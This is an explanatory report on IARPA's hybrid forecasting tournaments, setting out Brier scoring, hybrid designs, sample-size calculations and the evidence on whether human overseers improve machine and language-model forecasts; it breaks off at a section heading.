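# Lessons from government hybrid forecasting tournaments for human oversight of AI predictions

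## The government tournaments and how they scored forecasts

Hybrid forecasting combines human judgments with machine forecasts, or uses one to inform the other. Weather forecasters do this when they add their own judgment to the output of computer models. Between 2017 and 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested the idea on world events in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC). People and statistical models forecast hundreds of elections, prices, disease counts and conflicts, and an independent team scored the forecasts against the outcomes.

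An organisation that wants a person to oversee its AI predictions has to decide what that person sees, which predictions they may change, and how to find out whether the changes help. Tournaments offer a way to settle these questions, because every forecast is a number with a date, so researchers can check whether a human change to a machine forecast brought it closer to the outcome. The HFC's machine models were simple, however. Most were time-series models, which use statistics to extend a series of past numbers, such as monthly oil prices, into the future. Some lessons therefore apply to present AI systems better than others.

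### The crowd tournaments that came first

IARPA's earlier programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), relied on human forecasters. It started in 2010 and ran tournaments from 2011 to 2015. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five teams recruited thousands of participants, who answered about 100 questions a year on social, economic and political events. Each team combined its participants' judgments into one probability per question, a step called aggregation, and sent the result to an independent evaluator every day. The evaluator compared the teams with each other and with a benchmark, the unweighted average of a group of forecasters' predictions.

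The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won by a wide margin each year. By the end of the first year, it had reached the accuracy that IARPA required for the last year (Popular Science, *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*). Estimates of its lead vary. Seth Goldstein, who managed the HFC for IARPA, put it at more than 50% over benchmark methods in his planning slides (Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers’ Day*), while the government case study gives about 70%. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), written by the team's own leaders, reports a gain of as much as 60% over the simple mean of a control group. By any of these estimates, better methods removed at least half the error of a simple average.

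Mellers and colleagues credit five things: finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the top 2% ("superforecasters") in elite teams, and using a better formula to combine forecasts. The formula averaged the forecasts on an odds scale and raised the result to a power estimated from data. A power above 1 moves the probability towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising. This corrects a fault of averaging, because if ten people each say 70% based on different evidence, their combined evidence supports a forecast higher than 70%. In the case study's example, an average of 70% might go up to 90%, which takes a power of about 2.6 because the odds move from 7:3 to 9:1.

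The formula also explains a popular misreading of ACE, that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that this figure comes from comparing Good Judgment's best aggregation method with a prediction market in which analysts traded, apparently at low volume. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Anyone comparing human and machine forecasts can make the same mistake by crediting the forecasters with a gain that comes from how their forecasts were combined.

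The new programme added machines to a method that already worked, partly to save human time. Continuous forecasting took participants about an hour a week, and four of the five ACE teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough of them. Automated systems had no such limit but covered few topics. Goldstein cites one that read more than 30,000 data feeds and forecast civil unrest city by city. It caught 85% of events, and 70% of its alarms were correct, but it could not predict who would win an election. He planned 350 to 500 questions a year, over three times the ACE number, so that teams would have to use human attention sparingly. He also hoped to improve accuracy. In the launch announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, he said the hybrid approach had "strong potential to be more accurate than either method alone".

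### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA presented its plans to possible bidders in February 2016, published the formal call that September and announced the start of the programme on 18 August 2017. It gave contracts to three teams:

- HRL Laboratories, a research company that Boeing and General Motors own jointly, built a system named MATRICS. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes the idea as treating people and algorithms as peers in one crowd.
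- Raytheon BBN Technologies had a contract worth $14.5 million, by the account of Raytheon (2018). Its design, as Defence Online (2018) summarised it, offered forecasters search aids and alerts, showed them the machine's reasoning, and gave more weight to people with a good record.
- The University of Southern California (USC) led the team that built SAGE, short for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events. Its forecasters could see historical charts and, in some groups, the forecast of a time-series model.

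Three outside organisations, MITRE, Good Judgment Inc and Cultivate Labs, tested the systems.

The HFC assumed that a human would be involved, so its headline figures cannot be used to prove that the human was needed. Goldstein told the bidders that the analyst "will always be in the loop" in the intelligence community, and concluded that every method had to use human forecasters or forecasts based on human judgment. He ruled out machine models without human forecasters, as well as purely human crowds. The formal call superseded his slides, but the trials kept this design. A team succeeded if its hybrid beat the official human-only control, a group that forecast without charts or machine forecasts. Whether the machine would have done as well by itself was a secondary question.

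The assumption may still be sound. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives a statistical reason for using hybrids, that they are more accurate than humans alone, and a psychological one, that "humans can still be in charge". Accuracy scores can test only the statistical reason, so an organisation that keeps a human for the psychological one should probably say so openly rather than wait for the scores to justify it.

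The first trial (officially RCT-A) ran from 7 March to 7 September 2018, according to *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* by Beger and Ward (2018), who built the time-series module for the USC team. Forecasters answered more than 150 questions, such as what South Africa's long-term interest rate would be in July 2018 or how many people Boko Haram would kill in June. Volunteers were less active than the organisers had expected, so paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, joined in May. The first trial is hard to interpret because these workers entered only two of the three experimental groups and software faults showed some forecasters the wrong data.

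The second trial (RCT-B), from April to November 2019, was larger and more orderly. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports 398 questions, with 547 forecasters on SAGE and 538 in the human-only control, which the test team ran on a separate platform. SAGE's forecasters came from Mechanical Turk. They earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts and could win prizes of $50 to $200 for accuracy. Questions had two to five answer options and stayed open for 87 days on average. Each team could submit up to 40 official versions of its combined forecast for every question, and the best SAGE version scored about 10% better than the best control version.

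The rules also limited the machines. Models had to run automatically. Engineers could repair bugs, but they could not choose the data or tune the model for a particular question, and a new data source sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before forecasters saw the question. These conditions favour simple and robust models. SAGE had a model forecast to show on only 177 of the 398 questions, and showed it only to some groups. A language-model forecaster, an AI system built on a large language model that researches a question and gives a probability, can at least attempt all of them. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied how far SAGE's users trusted the model. They warn that their results apply only where the machine performs about as well relative to people as it did in their study. The same caution applies to most of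 the HFC's numbers, though its experimental designs and scoring transfer more easily.

IARPA planned a four-year programme but ended it in May 2020, after nearly three years. Its summary, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, reports a 10 percent increase in accuracy over the human-only baseline and lists BBN and USC as the prime performers. It does not list HRL, and a USC article from February 2020 already called the other two "the finalists" (Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*). Neither page explains why HRL is missing. Most of the published results come from the USC team, whereas the HRL and Raytheon announcements describe designs and contain no scores. The people who built SAGE therefore also wrote most of the analysis of it. But the control group belonged to the independent testers, and both sets of forecasts are public, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

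### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong after a single event. ACE and the HFC both used the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, to turn many such forecasts into a measure of accuracy. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the answer options:

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_C − o_C)²

Here C is the number of options, f is the probability the forecaster gave to an option, and o is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 72% to an event that happens scores (0.72 − 1)² + (0.28 − 0)², or about 0.157.

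| Probability given to "yes" | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 72% | 0.157 | 1.037 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 1.620 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 2.000 |

On a two-option question, giving each option equal probability scores 0.5 whatever happens, so 0.5 is the baseline to beat. With C options the baseline is (C − 1)/C, which is 0.67 for three options and 0.8 for five. Many researchers use only one of the two squared terms on yes-or-no questions, which halves every score and lowers the baseline to 0.25. An AI system's published score can therefore be compared directly with the HFC's only if both use the same scale.

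Goldstein gave the ACE state of the art as a score of about 0.15 and translated this as an average probability of about 72% on events that happen. That translation holds only for a forecaster who is equally confident every time. Someone who is completely certain on 40 questions and wrong on three of them also averages 0.15, but would be a much more dangerous adviser.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.42, but one who believes 70% and reports 90% can expect a worse 0.50. An overseer can use the same arithmetic to test an override, i.e. a change to a machine forecast before anyone uses it. Moving a forecast from 80% to 90% improves the score by 0.06 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.34 if it does not, so the change helps on average only when such events happen more than 85%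 of the time. In general, an override improves the expected score only if the true chance is closer to the new number than to the old one.

The HFC scored forecasts by their mean daily score, the average of the Brier scores for all the days a question was open. Each forecast carried forward until someone changed it. Suppose a team gives an even split for four days and then 90% for six, and the event happens. Its mean daily score is 0.212, although its final forecast alone would score 0.02. Forecasters therefore did better if they were right early and updated promptly. For individuals who joined a question late, the scorers filled in the missing days with their group's median score.

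Many questions asked for a range, such as which of four price bands a commodity would end up in, and a near miss on these should be penalized less than a far one. The ordinal variant of the Brier score does this, as Beger and Ward explain, by splitting the ordered options A, B, C and D at each boundary (A against BCD, AB against CD, ABC against D), scoring each split as a two-option question, and averaging the results. If D is the outcome, a forecaster who put 25% on D and 75% on C scores 0.375, while one who put the 75% on A scores 1.125. The ordinary score would be 1.125 for both. Since 154 of the 398 questions in the second trial had ordered options, the average score for the whole trial cannot be converted back into a probability as Goldstein did for ACE.

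Questions also differ in difficulty, and forecasters chose which ones to answer. To compare people or groups, Benjamin and colleagues therefore used standardised Brier scores, which are rescaled on each question to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative score is better than average.

Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. This is worth checking, but a calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. If a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time, someone who answers 30% to every question is calibrated and gets an average Brier score of 0.42 without distinguishing between cases. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, so an audit that reports only an AI system's calibration omits how well the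 system does the latter.

### Kinds of hybrid, and what the overseer does

Goldstein sorted hybrid methods into three types. A between-question hybrid assigns each question entirely to either humans or a machine. In his example, averaged expert forecasts predict changes of national leader in quasi-democracies, and a model of past frequencies predicts them in autocracies. A within-question hybrid combines a human and a machine forecast of the same event into one number, for instance by a weighted average. A composite hybrid has elements of both, and might show analysts a model's estimate on some questions and average the human and machine forecasts on others.

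The typology describes systems, but an organisation writing instructions for a person needs to know what that person does. That person can have one of four roles. For example, a model might give a 60% chance that a country's oil output will fall next month, while the overseer thinks the chance is 80%.

In the first role, the overseer sees the machine's 60% forecast and can change it, and their number is final. In the second, the overseer contributes a forecast but doesn't decide the final number. A formula averages it with the machine's, giving 70% with equal weights. Abeliuk and colleagues call these methods adjustment and combination, and describe them as the established ways of joining human judgment to statistics. SAGE used both. Forecasters saw the model's forecast and adjusted to it as much as they liked, and the system then combined their forecasts with the model's. MATRICS also gave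 people machine guidance first and combined the two sources at the end, according to *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024). This lets the machine influence the result twice, which makes it harder to tell what the people added.

An overseer may instead choose one source's forecast, either 60% or 80%, which requires knowing which kinds of question the model handles well. This is the between-question hybrid with a person assigning each question to a source, and it works only if the differences between question types are large and stable enough to learn.

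In the remaining role, the overseer does no forecasting and only checks the inputs. They check whether the oil series is up to date, whether the source has revised its past figures, and whether the system has matched the right data to the question. If something is wrong, they withdraw the 60% forecast or send it back. Benjamin and colleagues found that bad data was the main cause of poor model forecasts in the second trial, ahead of the choice of model, and that such errors were usually hard to find without rebuilding a series by hand from its source. The HFC did not assign this work to its forecasters, so the trials show that inputs need checking but did not measure how well a person would do it.

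## Testing whether people and machines together beat either alone

### Three scores on the same questions

To find out what a human overseer adds to an AI forecaster, an organisation needs to score the machine alone, people alone, and the two combined on the same questions. It then needs to compare the combined score with the machine's, because comparing it with the people's score shows only whether the machine helps people.

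In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two combined. They use "human augmentation" for a combination that beats people alone, and "human–AI synergy" for one that beats both people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone.

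Leaving out one of the scores can be badly misleading. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions with 69%. Without the AI's own score, the researchers would have reported a 14-point gain and missed that the combination was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the same set-up with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. If so, oversight that improves a weak model's accuracy may reduce a stronger model's, so the organisation should repeat the test after every major upgrade.

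Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found a similar pattern in a small pilot with language models, using 77 people's forecasts on 30 questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. On the HFC's scale, where lower is better, people alone averaged 0.294 and the language models alone 0.110. The 42 people who could consult a model averaged about 0.27, so it helped them a little, but submitting its forecast unchanged would have been far better. Nine of them, who reasoned back and forth with the model, averaged 0.076 and beat all four models in the study. However, Ming sorted people into groups only afterwards, by how they had worked, and 30 questions are too few to rank anyone reliably.

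Even people who are less accurate than the machine may be useful to it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate the gain from replacing one source with another, which they call replacement advantage, from the gain available by mixing the two, which they call combination value. They ask what a language model adds to an existing forecast, but the algebra is the same for people added to a machine. If m is the machine's probability and h the people's, the mixture is

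combined forecast = m + λ(h − m)

where λ is the share that the people's forecast gets. Let A be the average squared disagreement, (h − m)², and let M be the average of the disagreement times the machine's error, (h − m)(m − o), where o is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The best share is −M/A, and it lowers the machine's squared error by M²/A. M is negative when people tend to disagree with the machine in the direction of the truth.

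Suppose people typically differ from the machine by 20 percentage points, so A is 0.04, and suppose M is −0.01. Using the people's forecasts instead of the machine's would raise the squared error by 0.02, but giving them a quarter of the weight in a combined forecast would lower it by 0.0025. An organisation that compared only the two separate scores would discard the people's forecasts and miss that improvement.

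Tiwari and colleagues found such gains in practice, with the roles reversed. On 4,974 resolved questions, the best of four language models had a squared error about 25% higher than the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the language models' forecasts to the existing ones still cut the error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80 to 4.90%). They recalibrated the existing forecasts before making this comparison, to exclude any improvement that recalibration alone could supply. A test of human oversight should likewise recalibrate the machine's forecasts first, because a formula can tone down a habitually overconfident model more cheaply than an overseer can.

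### What the second trial compared

The HFC's second trial was the most complete attempt at such a test on world events, though it lacked a machine-only score. SAGE's 547 forecasters and the control's 538 came from the same pool of paid online workers and answered the same questions. The control group made slightly more forecasts, 79,611 against SAGE's 73,293. The USC team randomly assigned its own participants to groups that saw different information, but the control ran on a separate platform. The comparison between SAGE and the control therefore includes every difference between the two sites, such as charts, training and the order in which people saw questions.

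Each side could enter up to 60 experimental versions besides its 40 official ones. It could adjust 30 of the official versions during the season, but the other ten were locked. Every version needed a probability for every question on each day the question was open. If a version never answered a question, the scorers gave it equal probabilities for all the options, so no version could improve its average by skipping hard questions. The same rule would be useful in any comparison between an AI system and its overseers.

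Benjamin and colleagues report the best Brier scores on each side:

| | Best official version | Best experimental version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only control | 0.3398 | 0.3325 |
| SAGE | 0.3065 | 0.3052 |
| Difference | 0.0333 | 0.0273 |
| Reduction in Brier score | 9.8% | 8.2% |

IARPA does not show how it calculated its "10 percent increase in accuracy", but the official scores give that figure (0.0333 / 0.3398 = 9.8%). It is a reduction in squared error and does not mean that SAGE was right about 10% more events. A forecaster would improve by about the same amount by giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 61% instead of 59%. The figure also depends on the baseline, as SAGE's best official version was only 7.8% better than the control's best experimental version.

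SAGE's official lead is a Cohen's d of 0.126, which is a very small effect by the usual conventions. It means that SAGE's average was ahead by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread.

Because no machine competed alone, an organisation cannot use these scores to decide whether to keep its human forecasters. An organisation testing a language-model forecaster today can and should include the machine's own score on every question.

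In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) later used part of the second trial's data to compare people, the machine, and the two together. In their rule, one person and the machine each decide yes or no. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers tested the rule on 52 yes-or-no questions with 111 SAGE participants who had not seen model forecasts, using only forecasts made at least seven days before the outcome. The rule was right about 10 percentage points more often than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the machine alone.

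The hybrid rule beats both a three-person vote and the machine alone only when people and machine are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If each person is right 65% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 72% of the time, the hybrid rule 79% and the machine 80%. The second person sometimes corrects the machine's mistakes but more often overturns its correct decisions. If people are instead right 70% of the time and the machine 72%, the hybrid rule is right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for the vote and 72% for the machine.

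This result applies more to single reviewers than to crowds. A vote of three online workers is much weaker than a weighted average of hundreds, and the best human-only average in SAGE was slightly more accurate than the same model. Berger and colleagues also reduced every probability to a yes or a no, which discards the forecasters' confidence, and they used the model that had done best in the competition. But they found the same ranking on 422 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of human and AI forecasting, with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the machine. An organisation that plans to have one or two non-experts check a more accurate model should therefore expect to lose accuracy unless its own test shows otherwise.

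### Where the hybrid's advantage came from

Benjamin and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been with only some of SAGE's parts in place. They started from the best official control version and added the parts one at a time:

| Part added | Improvement in Brier score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's aggregation formula, applied to the control group's forecasts | 0.010 | 31% |
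| SAGE's own forecasters | 0.022 | 66% |
| Machine forecasts, at the aggregation stage | about 0.001 | 3% |

Nearly a third of the advantage came from a better formula for averaging human forecasts, mainly because it pushed them less towards the extremes early in the season. A purely human system could have used this formula too. If both sides of the trial had used the same formula, the gap would have been about 0.023, or 7% of the control's score.

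The largest share came from adding SAGE's forecasters to the control group's. The rules allowed this, and Goldstein had told bidders in 2016 that teams would receive the benchmark group's individual forecasts as they came in. SAGE's best version therefore drew on 1,085 people and almost 153,000 forecasts, about twice as many as the control had. The average individual score in all three SAGE groups was slightly worse than in the control, so much of the 66% may simply be the benefit of a larger crowd, which tends to cancel more individual errors.

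Nobody ran a human-only group of 1,085 people, so researchers can't use the published figures to separate the effect of crowd size from the effects of SAGE's charts, training and model forecasts. They could partly test the effect of crowd size with the public data by scoring random halves of the control group and measuring how much accuracy falls. If it falls by about 0.02, crowd size could explain most of the 66%.

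The last row of the table probably understates what the machines contributed. Of SAGE's 547 participants, 357 were in groups that could see model forecasts on the questions that had them, so the human results already include some of the models' influence. The machine forecasts were also added last, after more than a thousand people had supplied most of the available information. In a simulation, Benjamin and colleagues deleted participants at random and found that model forecasts helped keep the combined forecast accurate as human forecasts became scarce. Most organisations have only a handful of overseers, so the machine's share of their accuracy is likely to be much larger than 3%.

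Separate estimates of the machine's contribution are somewhat higher. On the questions for which SAGE's strongest model had a forecast, people who could see model forecasts produced a combined forecast with a 6% better Brier score than people who could not. Adding model forecasts at the aggregation stage improved the score by another 2 to 3%. Neither improvement was statistically significant by itself. Both are compatible with the 3% in the table, which is a share of the gap and amounts to only about 0.3% of the Brier score across all 398 questions. The 6% is more useful for judging SAGE's machines because it comes from comparing groups on the same platform whose members the team assigned at random.

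The second trial is therefore good evidence that the whole SAGE system beat the control, but weak evidence that the machines were the reason. An organisation can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. To isolate the machine's contribution, it should take the people-only and combined forecasts from equally large groups, using the same aggregation formula and the same news. The machine-only forecast should use the same model version and data as the combined one, so that comparing them measures the people's contribution.

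### Choosing the winner after the outcomes are known

Another weakness of the headline comparison is that 0.3065 and 0.3398 are each the best of 40 official scores, and nobody could know which version would score best until the questions had resolved. The best of many scores usually reflects luck as well as accuracy. If 40 versions were equally accurate and chance moved each one's average independently, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best would look about 0.011 better than it really was, which is a third of SAGE's lead.

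The true distortion is probably smaller, because the versions shared most of their inputs and luck tended to move their scores in the same direction. The control's best score also benefited from this kind of luck, which cancels some of the error. But SAGE could vary its machine inputs as well as its treatment of human forecasts, so it may have had more chances for one version to score well by luck. Benjamin and colleagues report only the best versions. Comparing the average SAGE version with the average control version would have helped settle this.

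The simplest remedy is to name one version in advance and judge the system only by that version. The HFC's locked versions made this possible, although the published results do not single them out. Otherwise, an organisation can choose its method on some questions and score it on others. Berger and colleagues did this for the cut-off at which their rule turned a machine probability into a yes. They chose the cut-off on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated the process 1,000 times with different splits, and the differences between the methods persisted.

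An organisation that has 20 reviewers and reports the record of the best one makes the same mistake with people instead of formulas.

### How many resolved questions a test needs

When two systems answer the same questions, the analyst should subtract one score from the other on each question and work with the differences. This removes most of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines the standardised paired difference, d_z, as the average of these differences divided by their standard deviation. The number of questions needed is then roughly

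n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d_z²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for comparing language models, which raises the same question of sample size.

| Standardised paired difference | Resolved questions for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,140 |
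| 0.10 | 785 |
| 0.126 | 494 |
| 0.20 | 196 |
| 0.30 | 87 |

If SAGE's 0.126 is a standardised paired difference, a test needs about 500 resolved questions to detect an advantage of that size. The second trial, with 398 questions, would have had about a 71% chance of detecting it. An organisation that resolves 20 questions a month would need about two years to reach 500.

That condition may not hold, because Benjamin and colleagues do not state which standard deviation they used and may have divided by the spread of the scores themselves. In that case, the number of questions needed depends on how strongly the two systems' scores correlate across questions, as *Equivalence Tests* explains for paired data. A correlation of 0.5 still requires about 500 questions, but 0.8 requires about 200 and 0.9 about 100. Two systems that share many forecasters could well have a correlation that high. An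 organisation should treat 500 as a planning figure and replace it once it has 50 or so resolved questions of its own, from which it can estimate the standard deviation of the differences directly.

Overrides need a similar calculation, and small ones are hard to judge. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, chance moves the gap between their average Brier scores (the version with one squared term) over N questions by a standard deviation of at most δ/√N. Suppose an overseer always moves the machine's forecast by ten percentage points and lands exactly on the true chance. The average gain is 0.01 per override, but the standard deviation for a single override can be as high as 0.1, when the event is about as likely as not. That gives a standardised difference of 0.10, so even this overseer needs about 785 overrides to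 show a benefit. With moves of 20 points it takes about 200, and with 30 points fewer than 90. When events are nearly certain either way, chance affects the scores less and fewer overrides are needed.

Forecasts that the overseer leaves unchanged don't count toward this total, because the difference on them is zero. If a test needs 500 overrides and the overseer changes one forecast in five, the organisation has to wait for 2,500 questions to resolve.

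Tests will probably need more predictions as AI forecasters improve and leave less for people to correct. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that detecting simulated advantages of only 0.003 to 0.008 over a prediction market's consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

An organisation that wants to remove human review cannot justify doing so with a 100-question test that finds no significant difference, because the test would probably have missed a modest benefit from the overseers. It has to decide in advance how small a difference it would ignore, then show that the true difference is smaller. Based on the figures in *Equivalence Tests*, ruling out a standardised paired difference of 0.1 in either direction takes about 857 questions for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero.

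All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the price of oil in the same month are closer to one question than to ten, since a single shock can decide them all. Tiwari and colleagues grouped their 4,974 questions by event or data series and counted 4,119 clusters. An organisation that forecasts the same few indicators every week would see a much larger drop from questions to clusters, and should plan its test around the number of separate events.

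## Finding out which questions people or machines forecast better

A machine that is less accurate than people overall may still be more accurate on some kinds of question. If an organisation knew which kinds, it could leave those to the machine and have its reviewers work on the rest. In the HFC, people and time-series models did well on different questions, but researchers could hardly tell in advance which would forecast a given question better. Language-model forecasters have since become roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, so an overseer can now expect to outperform the machine on fewer questions.

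### The first trial's results by data source

Beger and Ward report that in the first trial, the machine's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.39, compared with 0.43 for paid online workers and 0.32 for volunteers (lower is better). These averages are not directly comparable because the machine had forecasts for only 49 questions, while people answered all 156, and the extra questions were harder. On the 49 questions alone, paid workers who could not see the machine's forecast also averaged 0.39, and volunteers who could not see it averaged about 0.24.

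Beger and Ward also split the 49 questions by the source of their data. The machine did better than the volunteers on five of the 14 sources, and those five supplied 13 of the questions. Ten of the sources are below, including ACLED, a database of protests and political violence.

| Data source | Questions | Machine | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED, three or five answer options | 4 | 0.371 | 0.790 | 0.554 |
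| Boko Haram killings | 2 | 0.355 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | 0.231 | 0.517 | 0.321 |
| Stocks | 4 | 0.204 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| Gold price | 3 | 0.184 | 0.171 | 0.274 |
| OECD economic data | 7 | 0.430 | 0.356 | 0.534 |
| OPEC oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.209 | 0.222 |
| ACLED, yes or no | 7 | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.533 |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.386 | 0.121 | 0.220 |
| Financial series | 2 | 0.580 | 0.290 | 0.488 |

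The machine's three clear wins were all on monthly counts of killings or hacking incidents, which have to be added up from a long list of individual events. The machine did this automatically, but many forecasters would have lacked the technical skill to do it.

Beger and Ward give several likely reasons for the losses. Some of the machine's data were out of date, so it had to forecast further ahead than a person who looked up the latest figure. Monthly series gave it no new data between releases, so on a question that stayed open for a month or two, it might produce only one or two distinct forecasts, while people could follow the news. The software also could not easily read the PDF reports in which OPEC publishes its production figures, so the team used a substitute source that was sometimes far off. For Iraq's output in May 2018, the substitute put production in the wrong answer band.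 The machine scored 0.25 on that question, while volunteers who saw neither the chart nor the machine's forecast averaged 0.11 across only five forecasts.

These reasons have more to do with access to data than with forecasting skill, so they apply to another machine only if it has the same gaps in its data. The ACLED results are another reason not to sort questions by topic. The machine forecast better than people on questions with several answer options but worse on yes-or-no questions from the same database, possibly because of how the software converted a predicted number into probabilities.

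The samples are also far too small to support a rule, and Beger and Ward caution that the pattern may be random. If the gap between the machine and the volunteers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average gap over two questions has a standard error of 0.28, about as large as the gap on Boko Haram killings. Chance alone produces a gap of at least one standard error about a third of the time, so four or five of the 14 sources would show one even if the machine and the volunteers were equally good on everything.

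A common statistical remedy is to pull each type's result towards the overall average, and to pull harder when the type has few questions. A type with n questions keeps a weight of n/(n + k) on its own result, where k is the variance of the gap from question to question divided by the variance of the true gap from type to type. If the two standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.1, k is 16, and a type with two questions keeps a weight of only 11%. The volunteers, all counted as in the table, led the machine by about 0.11 across the 49 questions. The best estimate for Boko Haram killings is therefore that the volunteers were better by about 0.07. There would have to be at least seven questions with the same gap for the estimate to favour the machine.

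An organisation should therefore choose a few broad question types before it looks at any scores. Even then, it needs about 392 questions of each type to show that the standardised paired difference is 0.20 larger for one type than for another.

### The second trial's comparison on 153 questions

The second trial allowed a better comparison. Benjamin and colleagues tested two models on the 153 questions for which all their models had forecasts. One was a standard automatic time-series model, and the other averaged that model's forecasts with those of a second simple method. Both were more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best weighted combination of human forecasts. The participants who made those human forecasts had seen historical charts but no model forecasts.

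A few very bad forecasts caused part of this shortfall, and some of those were on questions with known data faults. With cleaner data, the models might have forecast as well as people.

The stronger model and the combined human forecasts often did well on different questions. Their scores across questions had a correlation of only 0.3, where 0 means the scores were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together.

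To predict which source would do better, Benjamin and colleagues examined many features of the questions and the data, singly and together. They found no group of questions on which one source was consistently ahead. Towards the end of the season, when more questions had resolved, they trained a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) to predict which model forecasts would beat the combined human forecast. On questions outside its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.60. This means that, given one model forecast that beat the people and one that did not, it would rank them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was somewhat better at identifying model forecasts that were likely to be very bad.

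Topic was also a poor guide in SAGE's overall results. Benjamin and colleagues found consistent differences by answer format, but none by topic, region or how long a question stayed open. They concluded that they should have built models for fewer questions and spent more time checking the data. An organisation that wants to divide questions between people and a machine could look first at the quality of the machine's data on each question, and then at the subject.

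### Why different strengths favour combining

If nobody can predict which source will do better, averaging the two is usually safer than choosing between them. With equal weights, the following holds exactly:

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (disagreement)² / 4

Whenever the sources disagree, the average therefore scores better than the mean of their two scores, although it may not beat the better source. In this invented example, the first two events happen and the last two do not:

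| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 0.170 |
| People | 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% | 0.170 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.125 |

An organisation that chose one source for each event would score 0.02 when it chose the better source and 0.32 when it chose the worse one. It would have to choose the better source 65% of the time to match the score from averaging. A predictor with an AUC of 0.60 would choose correctly about 57% of the time, if each source is better equally often and the predictor's ratings follow a normal distribution. Averaging would therefore be the better policy in this example.

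The same numbers show why the correlation of scores differs from the correlation of errors. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it can be positive or negative, but scoring squares the error and removes the sign. In the table, the correlation of scores is −1 because each source does well exactly where the other does badly. The correlation of errors is +0.47 because both sources' forecasts are too low when an event happens and too high when it does not. Two forecasters cannot err in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question, so their errors usually have a positive correlation, even when their scores have a negative one.

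With forecasts of a quantity, the opposite can happen. If one forecast of the oil price is $5 too high and another is $5 too low, their squared errors are identical, but their average is exactly right.

The second trial's 0.3 therefore shows that the model and the people had trouble with different questions. To work out how much averaging their forecasts would gain, an analyst needs the forecasts themselves, because the gain depends on how far apart they were.

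### Professional forecasters against bots

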